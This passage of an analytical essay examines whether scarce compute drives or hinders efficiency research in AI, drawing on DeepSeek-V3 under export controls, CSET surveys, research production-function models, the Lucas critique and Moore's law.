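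In all three cases, the researchers gave cost or the demand for compute as a reason for their work. This is some evidence for induced innovation, but it is weaker than it looks because papers usually open by explaining why their results are useful, and a method that saves compute is obviously useful when compute is expensive. The researchers also don't say what they would have worked on if compute had been cheap.

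### Chinese laboratories under export controls

A natural experiment, in which an outside event limits compute for some labs but not others, would be more convincing. The closest thing to one began in October 2022, when the US government restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia then sold Chinese customers the H800, a version of its H100 chip with slower connections to other chips, until new rules in 2023 restricted the H800 too.

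The best-known result from a restricted lab is DeepSeek-V3. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 H800 chips, using 2.788 million chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the training cost $5.576 million. DeepSeek described the model's performance as comparable to that of leading closed models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

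DeepSeek combined several ways of saving compute in DeepSeek-V3. The model has a mixture-of-experts design with 671 billion parameters, but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Meta's Llama 3 405B uses all 405 billion of its parameters, so DeepSeek-V3 needs about an eleventh as much arithmetic per token. DeepSeek also did much of the training with 8-bit numbers, and arranged the work so that chips could calculate and exchange data at the same time. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that DeepSeek used about an eighth as many chips as Meta used for Llama 3 405B.

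The $5.576 million covers only the official training run, and DeepSeek stated that it excludes earlier research and experiments on designs, methods and data. If that run took the same share of research compute as at MiniMax (23%) or Z.ai (12%), the full cost would have been between $24 million and $46 million.

DeepSeek's work on communication between chips is the most suggestive detail. The export rules had led Nvidia to slow this communication, and DeepSeek put great effort into keeping the slower links from delaying training, which is the kind of response Hicks's hypothesis predicts. But Shazeer and colleagues had already identified communication as a bottleneck for mixture-of-experts models at Google in 2017, where export controls played no part. DeepSeek would have needed to address it even with unrestricted chips, though perhaps less urgently.

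Lu interprets DeepSeek-V3 and recent changes to the attention mechanism in the Chinese Kimi models as responses to the pressure of scaling. That is plausible, but Lu doesn't test what the same labs would have done with more chips. DeepSeek's researchers gave a broader reason in their introduction. They wrote that they aimed for strong performance at an economical cost, and they didn't mention export controls.

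Several other differences could explain why DeepSeek needed so little compute. Mixture-of-experts layers and low-precision training both predate the export controls, so DeepSeek mainly improved and combined known methods. It also benefited from other labs' published research. A small company would have reason to economise even without the controls, and Meta may have preferred a simpler design because it could afford one. Comparing the two companies therefore doesn't separate the effect of the controls from the effects of budget, timing and engineering choices.

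Judging the effect of the restrictions by DeepSeek-V3 also introduces selection bias, because the model became famous for its efficiency. Labs that faced the same restrictions and produced nothing remarkable get much less attention, but they belong in the comparison too. A fair test would compare how quickly Chinese and foreign labs with similar budgets reduced the compute needed for a fixed level of performance, before and after the export controls of October 2022. If the gap changed in favour of the Chinese labs, the controls would be a likely cause.

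Even then, the controls could both encourage and hinder the search for cheaper methods. A lab with few chips gains more from each one it frees, but it has fewer to free and fewer for testing ideas.

### How researchers respond to limited compute

CSET asked researchers directly what limits their work. Its *Compute Survey 2022* ran in June and July of that year, a few months before the export controls. Lohn and Musser, who had forecast that growth in training compute would soon slow, helped write the resulting study.

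More than 400 AI researchers answered a CSET survey, which found that compute was not their main constraint. More of them named talent than compute as important to a project's success, as a priority for extra funding, and as a limit when choosing projects. They also cited a lack of data more often than a lack of compute as a reason for rejecting a project. Academics spent less money on compute than researchers in industry, but reported using similar amounts of hardware.

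Among researchers who gave a reason for revising a project, however, more than three quarters mentioned access to compute, according to *The AI innovation race*, law firm Gilbert + Tobin's summary of the study. Limited compute seems to change how researchers carry out a project more often than whether they start it. This fits the idea that cost pressure leads researchers to adapt, but they may adapt by training a smaller model or running fewer experiments rather than by looking for a cheaper method.

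CSET's survey may understate the pressure on the largest projects. It found that researchers who used more compute worried more about not having enough and more often wanted to spend extra money on it. Forecasters extend trends in how error changes with compute, and most of these trends depend on a few large models. The people who build those models are a small part of the research community. Other researchers may have chosen topics that need little compute because they couldn't afford more, and would then truthfully answer that compute doesn't limit them.

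Gilbert + Tobin report that 59% of respondents named compute as the most important cause of progress over the previous ten years, but only 40% expected it to be the most important over the next ten, with more choosing algorithms. CSET warned that self-interest may have influenced these predictions, since researchers invent the algorithms.

### Other reasons why methods improve

More efficient methods can be useful even when compute is cheap, because they let a lab train a better model on the same number of chips. Chinchilla came from DeepMind, the modern mixture-of-experts layer from Google, and 16-bit training from Baidu and Nvidia. These companies had more computing power than almost anyone else at the time. They looked for more efficient methods because they wanted to build models that even they could not otherwise train.

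The results from energy research are similar. Popp estimated that the median energy patent saved $14.5 million of energy in the long run, while the industries involved spent an average of $2.25 million on research per patent. At a fifth of the energy price, the median saving would still have exceeded the average research cost, although inventors would have received only part of that saving.

Developers also tend to use what they save to build better or larger models. DeepMind trained Chinchilla with as much compute as Gopher, so the whole efficiency gain went into better performance. Shazeer and colleagues trained a larger mixture-of-experts model with almost as many operations per word as the previous record holder. It reduced perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next word, from 34.7 to 28.0. In the longer term, they wanted to train a trillion-parameter model on a trillion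 words. DeepSeek wrote that its savings would let it make even larger models.

Efficiency and spending can rise together for years if labs reinvest their savings. Suppose a new method halves the compute needed for a given result. A lab that spends $100 million on training can cut its training budget to $50 million and get the same result, or keep spending $100 million and double its effective compute. With a scaling exponent of 9, doubling effective compute would lower an error rate of 10% to about 9.3%.

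Better methods almost automatically lower the cost of reaching a given result, but they can raise the cost of the best model, because a lab that gets more for each dollar has a reason to spend more. Forecasters therefore have to distinguish between the two costs.

Some ideas also have to wait for other technology. Researchers had studied mixtures of experts for more than two decades before Shazeer and colleagues made them work at large scale. Earlier attempts struggled because chips were bad at switching between parts of a network, and because most attempts used datasets too small to benefit from huge models. Low-precision training needs chips that can do low-precision arithmetic quickly. In such cases, progress may depend more on when the hardware and data arrive than on the cost of compute.

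In a study of energy patents, Popp found that higher energy prices and better existing knowledge each had a strong positive effect on invention. Cost pressure may therefore be most effective at producing cheaper methods when researchers already have half-developed ideas, as DeepSeek did, and much less effective when the available ideas have run out.

### How strong is the evidence?

If rising costs strongly drove efficiency gains, those gains should have accelerated as training became more expensive. Ho and colleagues found no strong evidence of this in language models. Their finding is only weak evidence against induced innovation, because their test was not very sensitive. Researchers may also have needed growing effort just to keep the same pace, if good ideas were becoming harder to find.

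The evidence that rising costs cause deep learning researchers to look for cheaper methods is weak. Researchers often cite cost as a motive, many revise projects when compute is short, and a lab with restricted chips produced an unusually efficient model. Induced innovation would predict all of this, but each observation has other good explanations. The energy studies are much stronger evidence that prices can redirect invention, though they concern different technologies and much smaller changes in cost.

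As a rough illustration, if the price of compute doubled and research on saving it responded like energy patenting, that research would increase by 28%. If efficiency then improved faster in the same proportion, with no delay and no diminishing returns, which is a generous assumption, an annual gain of 2.7-fold would become about 3.6-fold. The extra progress would take two and a half years to make up for the doubled price.

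## Does efficiency research slow down when computing power does?

A lab that can't buy more chips has a stronger reason to look for methods that need less compute, but it also has less compute to test them with. Researchers rarely know in advance whether an idea will work, so they train one small model with it and another without it, then repeat the comparison at larger sizes if the idea looks promising. The larger tests matter because a method that helps a small model can fail in a big one, and because some of the most valuable methods, such as the Transformer, have most of their advantage at large scale. If most good ideas need large tests, slower growth in compute will also slow the search for methods that save compute.

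AI companies spend far more on experiments and other research than on final training runs. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the leaders to need fewer experiments because they can copy what already works. MiniMax fits this expectation, but Z.ai used about the same share of its research compute for final runs as OpenAI did, with less than a twentieth of the budget. This spending suggests that companies think experiments are worth the money, but it doesn't show how much progress would slow without them.

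### Can researchers replace compute?

Economists describe research with a production function, a formula that turns inputs into output. A common form for AI research is:

research output = (γ × K^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

K is experimental compute, L is researchers' labour and γ is the weight on compute. As before, σ is the elasticity of substitution, here between compute and researchers. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to researchers, a lab that minimises its costs will use about σ% more compute per researcher. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).

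The table shows what this formula implies when compute and labour have equal weight.

| Elasticity of substitution | A tenth of the compute, same researchers | Ten times the researchers, same compute | Unlimited researchers, same compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (complements) | 18% of previous output | 1.8× | 2× |
| 0.71 | 24% | 2.4× | 6× |
| 0.83 | 28% | 2.8× | 32× |
| 1 | 32% | 3.2× | no limit |
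| 2 (substitutes) | 43% | 4.3× | no limit |

Losing compute slows efficiency research in every row of the table. The elasticity has a moderate effect on the size of the slowdown and an enormous effect on how much a large number of extra researchers could achieve. Most of the debate is about the effect of adding researchers, because AI systems may soon do the work of that many people.

One estimate of the elasticity of substitution between inputs in US manufacturing is 0.7. If it applied to AI research, it would limit progress to about six times its present speed, however many researchers joined in. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) finds such a low ceiling implausible. Good researchers can choose better ideas, design better experiments, stop failing runs early and learn more from small models, while a washing machine factory has no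 equivalent of a smaller experiment. Economists also tend to find higher elasticities over longer periods, perhaps because people reorganise production around whichever input is plentiful.

These are reasonable grounds for distrusting the manufacturing figure, but they don't provide a better estimate. Forethought chose a range of about 0.83 to 1, mainly by judging which ceilings seem believable.

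### A model in which compute sets the pace

Whitfill and colleagues take the opposite view as their starting point and assume that only compute limits research into methods. Their model has two equations. In the first, a system's time horizon, Y, depends on effective compute:

Y = F(A × C)

C is training compute, A is the efficiency of methods, and F can be any smooth function. The other equation describes how methods improve:

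dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is experimental compute. The exponent λ measures how much extra progress comes from extra experiments, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find as methods improve.

Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate of efficiency, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If E^λ grows faster than A^β, this growth rate rises, and A starts to catch up. If A^β grows faster, the growth rate falls. Efficiency therefore settles into growth at which the two rise equally fast:

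growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

Growth rates here are logarithmic, so doubling every year counts as half as fast as quadrupling every year. According to Whitfill and colleagues, the adjustment takes only months when compute is growing quickly and somewhat longer during a slowdown.

The time horizon grows with effective compute, at a rate that depends on how responsive it is:

growth of Y = ε × (growth of C + growth of A)

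Here ε is the percentage rise in the time horizon when training compute rises by 1% and methods stay the same. If training and experimental compute both grow at the rate g, substituting the earlier result gives:

growth of Y = ε × (1 + λ/β) × g

METR, a group that measures AI capabilities, found that the time horizon at 50% success doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Compute also grew at a steady rate, so given the model, ε must have been roughly constant. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

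Whitfill and colleagues estimate ε at 0.454 and use a value of 0.95 for λ/β. With these values, if compute grows fourfold a year, methods become about 3.7 times as efficient each year, effective compute grows 15-fold, and the time horizon doubles every seven months. If compute only doubles each year, methods become 1.9 times as efficient and the time horizon takes 14 months to double.

In the same model, if budgets are frozen and physical compute grows only 1.5-fold a year because chips get cheaper, methods would eventually improve by only about 1.5-fold a year too. This matches the slower of the two frozen-budget scenarios described earlier, the one in which the error takes nearly eight years to halve. If physical compute stopped growing, methods would still improve, but by a smaller percentage each year.

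### Testing the model

Whitfill and colleagues used two families of language models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, to test whether ε is constant. Models within each family differ in size but were trained in nearly the same way. If ε is constant, plotting time horizon against training compute on logarithmic axes should give straight lines with the same slope for both families.

A single slope explained 90.6% of the variation within the groups, across 30 data points and about four orders of magnitude of compute. The lines flattened somewhat at the highest levels of compute, perhaps in part because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, which left the largest model short of data. When Whitfill and colleagues replaced each model's actual compute with the least compute that could have reached the same loss, the share of variation explained rose to 94.9%.

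They rightly didn't consider this decisive. They estimated most of the time horizons from other benchmarks, and measured those for the Llama models less carefully than METR usually does. More importantly, the test covers only the effect of training compute when methods stay the same. It provides no evidence that experimental compute determines how quickly methods improve, which is the assumption that matters most for efficiency research. A model in which methods improved through researchers' labor alone could fit these lines equally well.

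Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's spending projections, as reported in September 2025. In these projections, compute grows at about its old rate until around 2028 and then slows. This slowdown causes the delay mentioned earlier, from 2029 to 2033, for a one-month time horizon at 50% success. At 80% success, the same horizon comes seven years later than it would if the past trend continued. Harder milestones are delayed longer because AI systems reach them after compute growth has slowed.

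The delays also depend heavily on whether the trend lines are straight. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed the slope to fall as compute grows, the delay in reaching a one-week horizon at 50% success rose from two years to seven.

Even the forecast without a slowdown may underestimate the pace of progress. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites tentative extrapolations in which AI systems can carry out months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. A faster trend would also bring the slowed forecast forward, because more of the progress would happen before compute growth slows.

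### Adding researchers to the model

Whitfill and colleagues call their assumption that labour doesn't limit progress contestable. It rules out a software-only intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI methods faster and faster without any extra chips. In an appendix, they replace experimental compute with a combination of compute and labour, E^(1−α) × L^α, where α is labour's weight. Efficiency then grows at the rate:

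(λ/β) × ((1 − α) × growth of E + α × growth of L)

If investors cut spending on chips and researchers together, halving compute growth still reduces the growth of the time horizon by 50%. If compute growth halves but OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, the reduction is about 45%.

That calculation gives labour a weight of 0.67, apparently by mistake. The figure comes from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), where it is the weight on compute. Swapping the weights changes the reduction to roughly 47%, so the mistake hardly matters here.

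Adding labour to the model changes little, partly because slower compute growth directly slows the growth of training runs, whatever happens to research. The appendix also assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and compute. If researchers could substitute labour for compute more easily, they could keep methods improving faster through a slowdown. If they couldn't substitute it at all, the original model would be close to right.

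### Which innovations need large scale?

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) sorts innovations by how much compute they need to be useful. Compute-independent innovations give similar gains at small and large scale, while compute-dependent ones help a lot when compute is plentiful but give little or no benefit at small scale, and may even do harm there. The paper measures each gain as the compute an old method needs divided by the compute a new one needs for the same performance.

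They took estimates from published results, then checked some by training small language models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters.

| Innovation | Class | Gain estimated from published work | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Dependent | 20–50× | not tested | not tested |
| Mixture of experts | Dependent | 7–11× | not tested | not tested |
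| Sparse attention (each token uses only some earlier tokens) | Dependent | 4.8–7× | 0.52× | 0.96× |
| Multi-query attention (less stored data when running a model) | Dependent | 1× | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Rotary embeddings (a way to encode word order) | Independent | 1.7× | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| Layer normalisation (rescaling of values inside the network) | Independent | 1.67× | 1.84× | 1.42× |

The largest estimated gains all come from compute-dependent innovations, which supports the idea that a field short of compute would miss its most valuable discoveries. A lab with only enough compute for the smaller model would have seen sparse attention double the compute needed and might well have dropped it. But rotary embeddings and layer normalisation show that researchers can find useful improvements with little compute. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that progress would continue even if compute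 stopped growing.

The study's experiments don't support its division between compute-dependent and compute-independent innovations very well, though. Combining three compute-independent innovations gave a 3.5-fold gain in the smaller model but only 1.8-fold in the larger one, which was roughly twice the size, so the gain was hardly independent of scale. The results for the two compute-dependent methods are also inconsistent. Both reached a lower loss than the baseline at the larger size, which should give a gain of at least 1 under the study's definition, but the reported gains are below 1.

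Sanderson and colleagues point out that researchers may discover a compute-dependent method in small experiments and get its full benefit only later. In that case, growth in compute matters more for confirming that the method works than for discovering it.

Past results may also overstate how much good methods depend on scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that labs may have developed methods suited to large training runs because they expected their compute to keep growing. Under a lasting shortage, they might look for methods that make better use of small runs, as many academics already do. This would be induced innovation of the kind Hicks described, and past trends would then be a poor guide to a period of scarce compute. However, nobody has yet shown that small-scale research can produce gains as large as the Transformer's.

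### Estimates from company budgets

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers from how four companies divided their spending. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period, so if companies responded by using much more compute per researcher, the two are probably substitutes.

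The answer depended entirely on how compute was measured. When it was measured in operations, the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers was 2.58, which makes them strong substitutes. When it was measured by the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its largest models, the elasticity was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would make researchers and experiments perfect complements.

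The two measures lead to different answers because models grew so quickly. Each operation became far cheaper, but the price of an experiment at the scale of the latest model rose faster than wages.

Neither number is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute, so they assumed that every company spent a third as much on it as on training every year. They took that ratio from a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Denain and Wu's figures for OpenAI that year suggest that it spent nine times as much on everything else as on final training runs, though the two sources may define research differently.

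The assumption that research compute is always a third of training compute most weakens the estimate based on large experiments. It implies that the number of full-scale experiments a company can run never changes. Training compute also appears on both sides of the regression, so any error in measuring it creates a spurious correlation. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong.

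They also give a reason to doubt the more optimistic estimate. If only the number of operations mattered, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the result, but it changed it completely. An earlier study, *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022), assumes an elasticity of 1, a convenient middle value, and checks this with more flexible formulas. The newer estimates are too far apart to support that value.

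Forethought argues from history that research does not need large experiments. Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so that supply could support fewer and fewer experiments near the frontier. If research needed such experiments, efficiency gains should have slowed, but there was no clear slowdown.

This is probably the best evidence that researchers can work around a shortage of large experiments, but it is weaker than it looks. Some of the measured gain in efficiency came from using the Transformer at ever larger scale rather than from new ideas. Total compute was also growing throughout, which makes it easier to learn from smaller experiments than when compute is constant.

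Better studies would not be hard to design. Ho and Whitfill propose giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing their progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests the cheaper alternative of asking research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### What Chinese laboratories expect

Chinese AI companies may soon provide a test. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for many overseas data centres that supply advanced computing power to Chinese companies. Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models, has released a major model about every six months. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, the company expects this interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas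 compute. One source said the computing capacity available in China could not make up the shortfall.

Z.ai's experience gives mixed evidence. The new rule could delay its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, which has about 3 trillion parameters, until the first quarter of 2027 or later. But days after the rule took effect, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and a design that the company says lets it match models three or four times as large. Z.ai must have started work on that design before the rule, though export controls had already restricted its access to chips for years.

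American companies have also become better at preventing distillation, in which developers train a model on the answers of a more capable one. The Business Times reports that this has slowed Moonshot and Z.ai. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects these safeguards to affect updates to existing models first, and the loss of computing power to affect the large training runs for new flagship models. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA the effect would vary by company. Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas data centres, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems that use Chinese chips.

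The reports are good evidence that developers expect less compute to slow progress. They are much weaker evidence about efficiency research, because a new model needs compute for its final training run as well as for experiments. With less compute, Moonshot could keep finding better methods at its old pace and still release models half as often. The reports are also only expectations, and they come from companies with an interest in how governments and investors see the restrictions.

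Over the longer term, too, many of the most important innovations came from labs with plenty of compute. OpenAI and Google produced scaling laws, reasoning models and modern language models based on the Transformer. Epoch AI therefore thinks labs with little compute probably innovate more slowly. However, its *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) also argues that scarcity pushes smaller labs to try risky ideas that could save a lot of compute, while a large lab may stick to proven methods because a failed training run costs it so much.

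Rich labs also attract more of the best researchers. Early-career salaries at OpenAI and Anthropic are about twice those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living, so compute may not be the main reason these two labs lead. A lab with few chips can also copy methods that others tested at scale. If compute growth slowed everywhere, there would be fewer methods to copy, so the success of labs with few chips may lead us to underestimate how much a worldwide slowdown would hold back efficiency research.

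### When AI systems do the research

AI systems could change the answer by supplying far more research labour than people can. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems completed 1% of research and development work at Anthropic with only high-level supervision in March 2026, and 26% in August. They estimate that a leading developer's compute could eventually run the equivalent of millions of top researchers.

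These researchers need chips, however. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes the amount of AI labour as compute multiplied by efficiency, L = C × A. Putting this labour into the standard equation for research, in place of human labour, gives:

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

Here δ is a constant. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, A has the exponent 1 − β, so progress fades if compute stops growing. In this model, better methods also produce more researchers, which raises the exponent to 1 − β + λ. If λ is larger than β, progress accelerates even with a fixed number of chips.

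Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of λ/β between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. At those values, and with no other obstacle, fully automated research would speed up tenfold in about a year and a half. But this calculation treats labour as the only input. If compute for experiments has a weight of two thirds, as Ho and Whitfill estimate, extra labour has only a third of that effect. The range then falls to roughly 0.4 to 0.6, well below the threshold of 1, and progress slows down.

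Whether efficiency research slows down with computing power depends on how large its experiments must be. Forethought points out that a method twice as efficient lets a lab run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. Both inputs then grow with A, and the threshold is easy to pass again. But if researchers must test ideas on models near the size of the largest ones, better methods don't let them run more tests, because a lab will use those methods to make its largest models more capable rather than to run each test with less computing power. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, but nobody knows how far that will work for the next generation.

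Current AI systems seem to raise research productivity by less than self-sustaining acceleration would require. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calculates that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index raised research productivity by 15%. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold productivity gain while its models improved by 16 points, or about 9% per point, which is probably an overestimate. The paper also describes an experiment by METR in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending per run, while human researchers kept finding more at about $2,500 for each 1% gain. This suggests that running more agents is not yet enough to keep progress going, though the agents' results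 came from a single run.

AI systems that do research also use chips that could otherwise run experiments. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. A company will make such a shift only if it expects the extra labour to be worth more than the experiments it displaces, so this is some evidence that labour, as well as compute, was limiting progress.

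Automation could make efficiency research faster but also more sensitive to a shortage of compute. If a lab with human researchers loses half its chips, it still has all its staff. Its research output falls to 71% of the previous level, assuming compute and labor have equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of 1. A fully automated lab would lose half its researchers as well as half its experiments, so its output would fall to 50% whatever the elasticity.

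## When does a trend survive a change in behaviour?

A shortage of compute could speed up or slow down the search for methods that need less compute, and nobody yet knows which effect is larger. Economists faced a general form of this problem in the 1970s, when governments were using relationships fitted to past data to choose between new policies. The Lucas critique, which Robert Lucas made in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), is that such a relationship can fail because people change their behaviour in response to the policy.

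### The Lucas critique

The forecasting models of the time consisted of equations for spending, investment, wages and prices. In outline, they had this form:

next period's economy = F(this period's economy, policy, parameters, random shocks)

Economists estimated their models' parameters from past data, put a new policy into the equations and read off the result. This works only if the parameters stay the same under the new policy. But the parameters summarise decisions that households and firms made while expecting certain conditions. When the conditions change, people decide differently, and the parameters change too.

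Lucas's best-known example concerns inflation. In past data, output tended to be higher when inflation was higher, and some economists concluded that a government could buy permanently higher output by accepting more inflation. Lucas offered a model in which firms produce more when the price of their own product rises relative to other prices. Each firm sees its own price straight away but has to guess what is happening to prices in general. If all prices rise unexpectedly, each firm partly mistakes this for stronger demand for its own product. The result is:

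output = normal output + s × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose inflation has averaged 2% for years, everyone expects 2%, and s is 0.5. In a year with 4% inflation, output will be 1% above normal, and a statistician who plots output against inflation will find a reliable upward slope. If the government then aims for 4% every year, firms come to expect 4%, and the extra output disappears. The slope s can change as well. When general inflation becomes more erratic, firms learn to attribute more of the changes in their own prices to it, so they adjust output less in response.

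In this model, how easily firms can shift production from one year to another should be fairly stable. It depends on people's tastes and on practical matters, such as whether the goods can be stored, and Lucas saw little reason for inflation to affect these. A forecast that depends only on such parameters can survive a change of policy.

Lucas praised the short-term forecasts that the big economic models made from fitted relationships, and attributed their success to forecasters correcting the parameters as new data came in. If the parameters drift a little each year, a forecast for next year can be accurate while one for the distant future is worthless. He thought part of the drift came from people adapting to new conditions, and added in a footnote that technological change also shifts the parameters for production, probably at random.

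The errors can be large. Lucas calculated the effect of an investment tax credit under two extreme assumptions. The credit was about seven times as powerful when firms expected it to disappear soon as when they expected it to last, because a temporary credit gave them a reason to invest immediately. With more realistic assumptions, the ratio was still about 4.5. Expectations could matter as much for AI labs, though perhaps with lasting changes prompting the larger response. A lab may wait out a chip shortage that it expects to end next year, but it has more reason to develop methods that need fewer chips if it expects the shortage to last.

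Economists have since disagreed about how often policy changes really break fitted relationships, partly because the statistical tests for such breaks are weak.

### What can stay fixed in a compute-error trend

A compute-error trend has the same structure as Lucas's equations, because its exponent partly reflects researchers' decisions. Some parts of the trend depend on these decisions more than others.

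| Component | Likely effect of a shortage of compute |
|---|---|
| Statistical lower bound on the exponent | None |
| Exponent of one frozen method | None, as long as researchers keep the method |
| Share of research effort spent on saving compute | Probably rises |
| Compute available for testing new methods | Probably falls |
| Budgets and targets | Change in either direction |

The lower bound of 4 that Thompson and colleagues derived on the exponent is the closest thing in deep learning to a parameter that behaviour can't alter, although it still depends on researchers choosing to keep networks overparameterised. A forecast based only on this bound would avoid the Lucas critique, but it would be almost useless because the exponents of published models are much higher.

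The other components determine how far above the bound the field ends up. If g is the factor by which better methods reduce the compute needed while the field halves its error, then:

exponent of the field-wide trend = exponent of the frozen method − log₂(g)

With a frozen-method exponent of 12 and an eightfold gain per halving, the field-wide exponent is 12 − 3 = 9, so the next halving takes 512 times the compute. A forecaster who extends the old line assumes that g will stay at eight. If cost pressure doubles the gain to 16-fold, the exponent falls to 8 and the next halving takes 256 times the compute. If a lack of experiments halves the gain to fourfold, the exponent rises to 10 and the next halving takes 1,024 times the compute.

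Deep learning also differs from Lucas's examples in a way that makes extrapolation safer. A government can change its inflation policy overnight, but training costs rose throughout the years that the trend lines cover. Researchers were already responding to those rising costs, so the fitted lines include some of that response. The critique has more force when conditions change abruptly, such as when investors freeze budgets or a government cuts off the supply of chips.

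### Why a long trend can survive

The best defence of extrapolation is that a long, field-wide trend already includes many occasions on which people ran into an obstacle and found a way round it. Thompson and colleagues relied on a version of this argument when they said that field-wide trends capture innovation. On this view, new adaptations are no reason to expect the trend to break. It breaks only if the pace or size of adaptations changes.

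Suppose a new technique arrives in some industry every six years, and each one improves performance eightfold before reaching its limit. Performance then doubles every two years on average. An engineer who studies the current technique will correctly predict that it is about to reach its limit, but may wrongly conclude that progress will stop. A forecaster who knows nothing about the techniques and extends the past trend will do better. But if the gap between techniques grows to nine years, performance will double only every three years, and extending the earlier trend will overestimate progress even though the industry keeps adapting.

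The most famous trend of this kind is Moore's law, the prediction by Intel's Gordon Moore that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) found that transistor costs fell by about 39% a year on average over 38 years of data.

Chipmakers had to change techniques repeatedly to keep fitting more transistors on a chip. They print circuits with light, and they moved from visible light with a wavelength of 436 nanometres to extreme ultraviolet light at 13.5 nanometres. In 2007 Intel changed the insulating material inside its transistors because the old layer had become so thin that current leaked through it. A few years later it replaced flat transistors with ones that stand up from the surface of the chip like fins. At each stage, engineers could identify a physical limit that the existing method was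 about to reach.

Chip density kept doubling because companies hired researchers fast enough to make up for falling research productivity. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, define research productivity as the growth rate divided by the number of researchers. They found that doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Research productivity fell by about 6.8% a year, according to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), which covered an earlier version of the study.

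Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment on the same early version, objects to the word "harder". Density had doubled about 25 times since the early 1970s, so chips were some 32 million times as dense. It argues that there is no reason why doubling so large a number should take the same effort as doubling a small one. That is a fair point about what counts as normal, but it makes little difference to a forecaster, who needs to know whether the effort will keep growing, whatever economists call the reason.

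The figures suggest that if chipmakers had stopped adding researchers and productivity had kept falling by 6.8% a year, the growth rate of density would have halved in roughly ten years. If productivity instead depends on how many ideas researchers have already used up, its decline would have slowed along with progress, and the halving would have taken roughly 15 years. Either way, the doubling time would have lengthened gradually, and a forecaster might not have noticed for the first few years.

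Research inputs have grown much faster in deep learning than in chipmaking. Compute for experiments grew along with compute for training, and the leading labs hired quickly. Measured efficiency rose about 2.7-fold a year while experimental compute and research staff were both growing. To extend that trend, a forecaster has to assume that both will keep growing or that AI systems will supply the missing research effort, because holding effort at today's level may not be enough.

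Moore's law is also an unusually favourable example. It is famous because it lasted, and chipmakers spent decades planning their products and research around it, which probably helped coordinate the work that made it come true. Processor clock speeds had risen with transistor density for decades, so data from the same industry supported extrapolating both trends. But around 2005 clock speeds stopped rising at the old rate, while density continued to grow and chipmakers used the extra transistors to put several processors on one chip.

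### A projection that left adaptation out

*The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows and colleagues, 1972) is the standard example of the opposite approach. The Club of Rome, a group of business leaders, scientists and officials, commissioned it from researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The researchers built a computer model, World3, that linked population, capital, food production, pollution and non-renewable resources.

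Hecox's *Limits to Growth Revisited* (1976) describes the model's "standard run", which assumed "no major change in the physical, economic, or social relationships" that had governed the world's development. In that run, industry grows exponentially until shrinking resources slow it, but population and pollution keep growing for a while because they respond with a delay. Then food and medical services decline, and population collapses well before 2100.

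Meadows and colleagues' standard run was a conditional projection, like the one Thompson and colleagues made for ImageNet. MacNeil (2025) points out in *Modelling innovation as toxic (techno-economic) positivity* that Meadows and colleagues warned readers that their graphs were not exact predictions. But they went further than Thompson and colleagues. They also ran the model with what they considered the most optimistic assumptions about technology, found that the simulated world still collapsed before 2100, and concluded that only a deliberate halt to the growth of population and capital would prevent this.

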